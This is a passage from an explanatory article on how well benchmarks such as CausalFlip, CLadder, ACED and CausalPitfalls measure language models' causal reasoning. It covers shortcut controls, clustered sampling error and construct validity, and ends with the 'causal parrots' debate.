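The last method gives the model less and less credit for reproducing the reasoning as training goes on, which is meant to make it reason internally.

Training on answers alone barely changed the scores. Wang, Zhu and Li attribute this to reliance on similar wording. But a model that consistently copied the answer from the paired question would have scored 0%, and the trained model scored about the same as before training. It may instead have learned nothing useful about the test questions.

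Wang, Zhu and Li then added a passage of irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full written reasoning and 9 points for the model whose written reasoning was gradually removed during training. They conclude that the second model relies less on surface wording. The result also reflects a simpler difference in training, since the first model had to keep reproducing the irrelevant passage throughout, while the second could gradually stop.

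### Does CausalFlip test reasoning or knowledge?

The candy party story states who affects whom, but CausalFlip's test prompts contain only the question, without a description of the graph. To answer the umbrella question, a model must already know that monsoons increase both umbrella sales and traffic. If it answers wrongly, it may have reasoned badly about a common cause, or it may not have known that monsoons increase traffic.

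The training examples with written reasoning supply some of this knowledge. For a question like the one about umbrellas, the written reasoning includes the facts that no causal path leads from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third removes the misleading connection between them. These facts identify the third event as a common cause, which is what the paired test question is about. The large improvement from written reasoning may therefore come partly from learning the graph for those particular events. Training on answers alone provides much less of this information. Testing the model on events that never appeared in training would separate the effect of learning these graphs from any improvement in causal reasoning.

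The choice of events may also allow a shortcut. Monsoons are obviously related to umbrellas and traffic, while city budget week has no obvious connection to typing. If other pairs follow this pattern, a model could answer by judging whether the third event seems related to the other two. If it does, the answer is "no" to the first form of question and "yes" to the second. If it does not, the answers are reversed. The model would need only a sense of which words go together, and the benchmark is supposed to penalise relying on that.

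Stating the graph in the prompt would make CausalFlip a test of reasoning from given rules. The paired questions would still be useful, because a model would have to use the graph to tell them apart. Replacing the unrelated events with plausible ones and stating in the prompt that they have no effect would remove the other shortcut.

### Stories told in reverse

Templates also keep events in a predictable order. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models rely on that order instead of reading the text. They had language models write roughly 2,500 short narratives, each based on a known chain of events. Some narratives gave causes before their effects, and others gave the effects first. For example, a narrative of the second kind might say that a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, and then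 that the wine tasting took place because of an art exhibition. When members of the team read 100 of the narratives without seeing the underlying chains, they recovered the right chain for 98.

GPT-4o did very well at identifying which events caused which when the story ran forwards, but clearly worse when it ran backwards. It did worse still on longer backward stories. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor including worked examples in the prompt helped much.

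Yamin and colleagues then asked the model to write out the whole causal chain and took the answers directly from the chain. This worked about as well for backward stories as for forward ones. When they gave the model its own chain together with the story and asked the question again, the advantage disappeared. They suspect that building the chain makes a model read the whole story, and that it goes back to the shortcut when it sees the story again.

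The prompt for extracting the chain may also have helped, at least in the experiments based on real causal claims. It lists all the events for the model to arrange in a single chain. In a chain, every event causes all the later ones, so the model only has to put the events in order. The ordinary question lacks this information. For stories in which one event had several causes or several effects, extracting a graph did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that the hint about the chain matters.

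### Stories that contradict what a model believes

Yamin and colleagues also tested prior beliefs. They took causal relations from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web, and joined them into chains. They then asked the model, without the story, whether it would be unusual for one event in the chain to affect another. This divided the pairs of events into those that fitted its beliefs and those that conflicted with them. The "semi-synthetic" stories have text by a language model, and the "real-world" ones consist of sentences from the web:

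| Stories | Beliefs | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic | agree | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Semi-synthetic | conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real-world | agree | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real-world | conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Conflict with prior beliefs lowered accuracy by 26 to 39 points. The high scores for extracted chains suggest that the model could usually find the order of events in the text, so poor reading alone does not explain the errors.

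A wrong answer can still mean either that the model missed what the story says or that it understood the story but did not accept its premise. When a story claims that lack of sleep made someone cheerful, a reader asked "Did a stressful job cause increased happiness?" might reasonably answer from knowledge of the world. The prompts for the CauseNet stories reduce this problem by calling the narrative hypothetical and asking what follows "according to" it. CLadder's anti-commonsense questions and the candy party scenario's phrase "regardless of the candy distribution" also depend on the model accepting a premise.

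Some of the real-world stories do not support the answer that counts as correct. One, assembled by a program, is supposed to describe a chain from bankruptcy to bad credit, then to rejection and finally to anger. But the sentences about bad credit refer to rejected loan applications, and the sentence about anger refers to a bully who feels rejected by other people. A model that denied that bankruptcy caused the anger would lose a point, even though the story does not connect the two. Hand-written scenarios can avoid this because their author can make sure that the same word refers to the same event throughout.

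## How far results from a few scenarios can be extended

Suppose a model answers every question about Anna's effect on Dave correctly. The result might support a claim about other parties under the same rules, about other stories with stated rules, or about understanding causes in general. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim about the model | What has to vary in the test | Evidence needed |
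|---|---|---|
| It can answer questions about new parties | The candy counts | A random sample of contexts that covers the eight distinct cases |
| It can solve new puzzles with stated rules | The story, graph and equations | Many scenarios, drawn at random from a defined set |
| It understands causes | How much the prompt gives away | Tests of finding rules and gathering evidence as well as applying rules |

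### New parties under the same rules

Claims about a model's accuracy on new parties are the easiest to support, because the puzzle's author chose the distribution of candy counts and a program can sample from it. If a model answers correctly for 90 of 100 random parties, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 3 percentage points. A program could also test all 20,736 parties, and the only remaining uncertainty would come from randomness in the model's answers.

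*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes randomness in a model's answers from chance in which questions a test includes. Collecting several answers to each question reduces only the randomness in the answers. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, ten answers per question cut the variance of the average score by 60%, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On those assumptions, Hüyük and colleagues' 1,000 answers, ten at each of 100 parties, give an estimate only as precise as one answer at each of 250 parties would.

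### Why a thousand questions can be worth twenty

Questions about the same scenario share its rules and wording, so a model that misreads one rule will get many of them wrong together. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster. If n questions come in clusters of m, and r is the correlation between scores within a cluster, they carry as much information as this many independent questions:

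```
effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

When r is 0, every question counts in full. When r is 1, each scenario counts as a single question. With r = 0.2, the value of 1,000 questions depends heavily on how many scenarios they come from:

| Scenarios | Questions per scenario | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

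Writing more questions about the same four scenarios adds almost no precision, since even a million would give only as much information as 20 independent questions. For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points if the questions are treated as independent, but 9 points after accounting for the similarity of questions about the same scenario. Even the 9-point figure is only a rough estimate, because it is hard to estimate how much scenarios differ from only four of them.

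The right value of r depends on the test. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three existing benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. This implies an r of about 0.28, and means the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

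Hüyük and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the within-cluster correlation, r, for causal puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning on factual and counterfactual questions, Phi-3 mini's in-domain error rates for five relations in the applied scenarios ranged from 0.9% to 38.7%. If each relation is treated as a cluster, r is between 0.15 and 0.2.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, which cancels out differences in difficulty that affect both. This helps with scenarios too, but four scenarios still give only four differences. If training had no effect, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen (about 6%), so even improvement on all four would miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

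How far a result extends also depends on what was sampled. When Yu and Zhou replaced variable names with placeholders, all five of their smaller models lost accuracy on intervention questions, which would happen by chance one time in 32. This is evidence about other models but much weaker evidence about other stories, because the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the story's subject.

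None of these methods is new. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing model evaluations, argues that researchers already had the statistics but lacked standard software for applying them.

### Four passes out of four

A researcher can also mark each scenario as a pass or a fail. If a model would pass a share p of all scenarios of some kind, it passes four random ones with probability p⁴, which is 5% when p is 47%. Four passes out of four therefore give a 95% lower bound of 47% on p, so the model might still fail more than half of all such scenarios. (A two-sided interval would start at 40%.) With three passes out of four, the lower bound falls to 25%. To show with the same confidence that a model would pass at least 90% of scenarios, a researcher would need 29 passes in a row.

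These bounds assume random sampling, but Hüyük and colleagues chose their four stories (the candy party, the cancer patient, the power line and the download) by hand, partly because the graphs allow certain transfer tests. The stories weren't drawn from a larger set, and they might be easier or harder than most, which no formula can correct for. The published transfer averages are even weaker evidence, since each covers only one or two scenarios.

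Hand-picked questions are common in language model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their questions, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

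A program that generates scenarios solves the sampling problem because it defines the set they are drawn from. If a model passed all 200 random scenarios from one generator, the lower bound on its pass rate would be 98.5%, but only for scenarios from that generator. Lu and colleagues' 200 test models all have ten variables and the same kind of probability tables, so even a perfect score on them would not show how well a language model handles a story like the candy party. For hand-written puzzles, a designer could have many people write scenarios to the same specification and pick some at random for the test.

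### How strict a pass should be

The bound also depends on what counts as a pass. A strict rule for the candy party would require correct answers to the factual and counterfactual questions in all eight cases. A model that gets each of these 16 questions right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 44% of the time. The same model would nearly always pass if the rule were "at least 80% correct". Choosing the rule after seeing the results would make the bound meaningless.

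*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stricter scoring lowers current models' scores. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, written in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

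Some of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the questions are not typical easy ones. Only two families, with eight questions between them, test causal or counterfactual reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The figure of 85.8% therefore can't be applied to causal puzzles, but a designer could use the same method by writing each scenario in four versions, with different names, wording and order of rules, and reporting how often a model gets all four right.

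### From puzzle scores to causal understanding

Even a large random sample of puzzles would not show whether puzzles are a good test of causal understanding. This is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with any justification of their construct validity.

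One part of construct validity is whether the test covers every important aspect of the ability. A puzzle with stated rules covers the application of known rules. Someone investigating a real party would first have to do several other things:

- decide what to record, such as moods and candies but perhaps not the music
- work out who affects whom
- choose whose mood to change, and at which parties
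- allow for chance and for mistakes in the records

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks for the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and that their scores should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' counterfactual scores on the candy party puzzle rose and fell exactly with their scores on comparing numbers, the puzzle might be measuring how carefully they handle numbers.

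### When the model has to run the experiments

Leading models such as GPT-5.5 do well when the prompt states the rules, as on CLadder. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems where the rules are hidden.

The harder part of the benchmark, ACED-REPAIR, describes a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model gets a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and can run 15 experiments to find a fix, each returning data on 400 units. The names are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the benefit of the best known fix and the model's explanation of the cause is mostly right.

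In the other part, ACED-QUERY, the question says what to find out. The main tasks ask for all the causes or effects of a variable, or for a decision such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. Simpler questions name a single effect or probability. The ACED-QUERY scores below are for an agent design that separates planning, analysis and interpretation:

| Model | ACED-REPAIR, accepted | ACED-QUERY, main tasks | ACED-QUERY, simpler questions |
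|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 47% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 90% | 96% |

These results are poor evidence for a single causal reasoning ability. Across the twelve models tested on both the repairs and the main tasks, the rank correlation between the two is 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without the two GPT-6 models, it is 0.85. Part of the difference between the rankings comes from the software around the models, because both GPT-6 models score 77% on the main tasks with a simpler design that lets them write code. A low score can therefore reflect how a model works with a particular set of tools.

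In one of the nine causal structures in ACED-REPAIR, two controls work mainly in combination, just as Anna and Bill must both be happy to make Dave happy when he has few candies. If both are unhappy, cheering up only one has no effect on Dave, so an investigator who tests one guest at a time may conclude that neither matters. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 3% of the systems with this structure, GPT-6.1 Sol 50% and GPT-6 Astra 61%, though the GPT-6 figures come from only six systems, with three runs each. Models don't have to discover the combination in the candy party, because the story states that both guests must be happy.

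No model fixed more than 6% of systems with either of two other structures. In one, two independent causes each explained part of the loss. In the other, a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

Models may fail for several reasons. By default, a model sees only its latest result and its own notes. Showing it the whole history raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56%, so some failures came from poor record-keeping. Chance also affects the results. GPT-6.1 Sol had 43%, 22% and 31% of its repairs accepted in three runs on the same systems. A simple script fixed 51% of systems by ranking controls by their correlation with output and then testing them. This was nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's 53%, though the script could not explain the causes well. Finding a fix is therefore weak evidence of causal understanding by itself.

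ACED gives the model a list of variables, so the model has to choose among them but never has to think of one. According to Chen and colleagues, ACED also does not yet cover change over time, measurement error or open-ended experiment design.

### Noisy data and misleading names

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a test of whether models avoid common statistical mistakes. It has 75 questions, with datasets of more than 500 cases each. In one question, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects who takes it and who recovers. In the easiest version, the model is told to adjust for age, while in the hardest it is asked only whether the drug affects recovery.

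OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the ten models Du and colleagues tested, with 40.7% of the available marks when it answered directly and 43.0% when it could write code to analyse the data. Its direct score fell from 60.7% to 17.8% as they removed the hints. A puzzle with stated rules resembles the version with the most hints, so a high score on such a puzzle may not predict a high score on problems where the model has to identify the trap without help.

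GPT-4o awarded marks for points such as naming the confounder (the common cause that distorts the comparison), so the scores are not percentages of correct conclusions. A model that reached the right conclusion could lose marks for not mentioning the confounder, especially on a question that did not ask about it. GPT-4o's marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum, which is a lot when most models averaged below 40%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are also out of date.

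In one example, Du and colleagues gave three models data in which a drink was either good or bad for health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it entirely by its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, so it ignored the name and apparently the data too. All three models were right in two of the four cases, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

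Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) make a similar point in their survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. Models do very well on CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions that usually change a single premise, but real cases often involve long texts, several interacting events and unobserved factors. They found few benchmarks based on practical material such as clinical records or legal cases.

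### The "causal parrots" argument

Even a model that passed all these tests might be repeating what people have written about causes. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models do this. They start from a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. A model trained only on text can still pick up those assumptions, because people write down what they know about causes.

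In one example, countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Those figures alone cannot show whether chocolate helps. A reader who also learns that national wealth explains both can work out that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates, which answers a question about an intervention without an experiment.

Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta SCM" for a structural causal model (SCM) whose variables include facts about another SCM. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They expect the same of fine-tuned models, except that the facts come from the fine-tuning examples. Phi-3 mini's results partly fit this conjecture, since its counterfactual answers improved much more on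 relations it had trained on than on new ones.

Zečević and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would require finding the source of the causal facts in the training text and showing that repeating them minimised the error. They consider both steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they test only whether models answer causal questions correctly. A model could answer correctly by either reciting or reasoning.

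The paper's own results include a difficult case for the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", although no training text could have stated those facts. The conjecture could still hold if general patterns learned from text, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C", count as recited facts. But it would then rule out very little, because someone who learned logic from a textbook would also count as reciting.

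The argument also depends on what "understanding" means. Zečević and colleagues suggest that people arguably use the word for learning from physical measurements, not for reading the result in an encyclopedia. By that definition, a model could not show understanding by solving puzzles with stated rules, however high it scored.

### Replies and later evidence

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply to an earlier version of the argument, namely that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". They trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert's experiments on systems of five variables, A to E. D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent could first set each variable and watch what happened, and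 then had to make E as large as possible.

The agent came close to the best possible result. Its choices were also closer to the optimal strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E. The agent transferred what it had learned to a causal relation deliberately left out of training, much like a model trained on Anna's effect on Dave and tested on Bill's. Unlike in that example, every training episode had a new graph, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one relation.

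The result is limited because the agent had to intervene during the test, not just observe. It had also learned from records of interventions it had not chosen, and ordinary text contains far fewer complete experiments. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only to predict text, could apply intervention strategies to new cases when the prompt included worked examples with explanations.

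*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a version of the parrot view, with the hypothesis that models answer familiar causal questions from knowledge in their training text and do poorly when the causal knowledge is new. However, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better at causal reasoning when a text was in their training data, which is some evidence against the idea that they recite what they have read. This does not settle the question, because the models might have learned the relations but been unable to recall them.

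Yu and Zhou's placeholder results support the parrot view, and the drop persisted in models of up to 671 billion parameters, including several from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5's steady accuracy on CLadder's nonsense stories is evidence against that view, because a model could not easily achieve it by reciting individual facts. Models may still be learning patterns in how benchmark questions are written, a weaker claim that shortcut controls can test.

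### What a small puzzle can establish

Failures on a few scenarios can support firmer conclusions than successes. A model that passes all four scenarios in a test may still fail half of all scenarios, but one scenario that it reliably gets wrong disproves the claim that it can always reason from stated rules. The failure has to persist across repeated attempts and different wordings, and the answer key has to be correct, which it was not for some power line questions. Even then, the failure disproves only the general claim, since a model that fails one party scenario might still pass most others.

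Small puzzles are also good for finding out why a model fails. Chen and colleagues write that separating failures of causal reasoning, statistical inference and search in ACED-REPAIR would need further controlled experiments. A candy party is simple enough to change one thing at a time. For systems where two controls work only in combination, a researcher could write three versions of a party at which Anna and Bill are both unhappy and Dave has few candies:

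| What the model receives | What failure on this version alone would suggest |
|---|---|
| The rules | Difficulty applying a rule with two conditions |
| Dave's mood after someone cheers up Anna, Bill, or both | Difficulty inferring a joint effect from results |
| A limited number of chances to choose whom to cheer up | Difficulty choosing informative experiments |

The three versions keep the same people and underlying rule, so differences in a model's results between them cannot come from one story being harder than another. If a model handled the first two versions and failed the third, the likely fault would be its choice of experiments. A researcher would have to build the three versions for the greenhouse too to find out whether the same fault explains failed repairs there.
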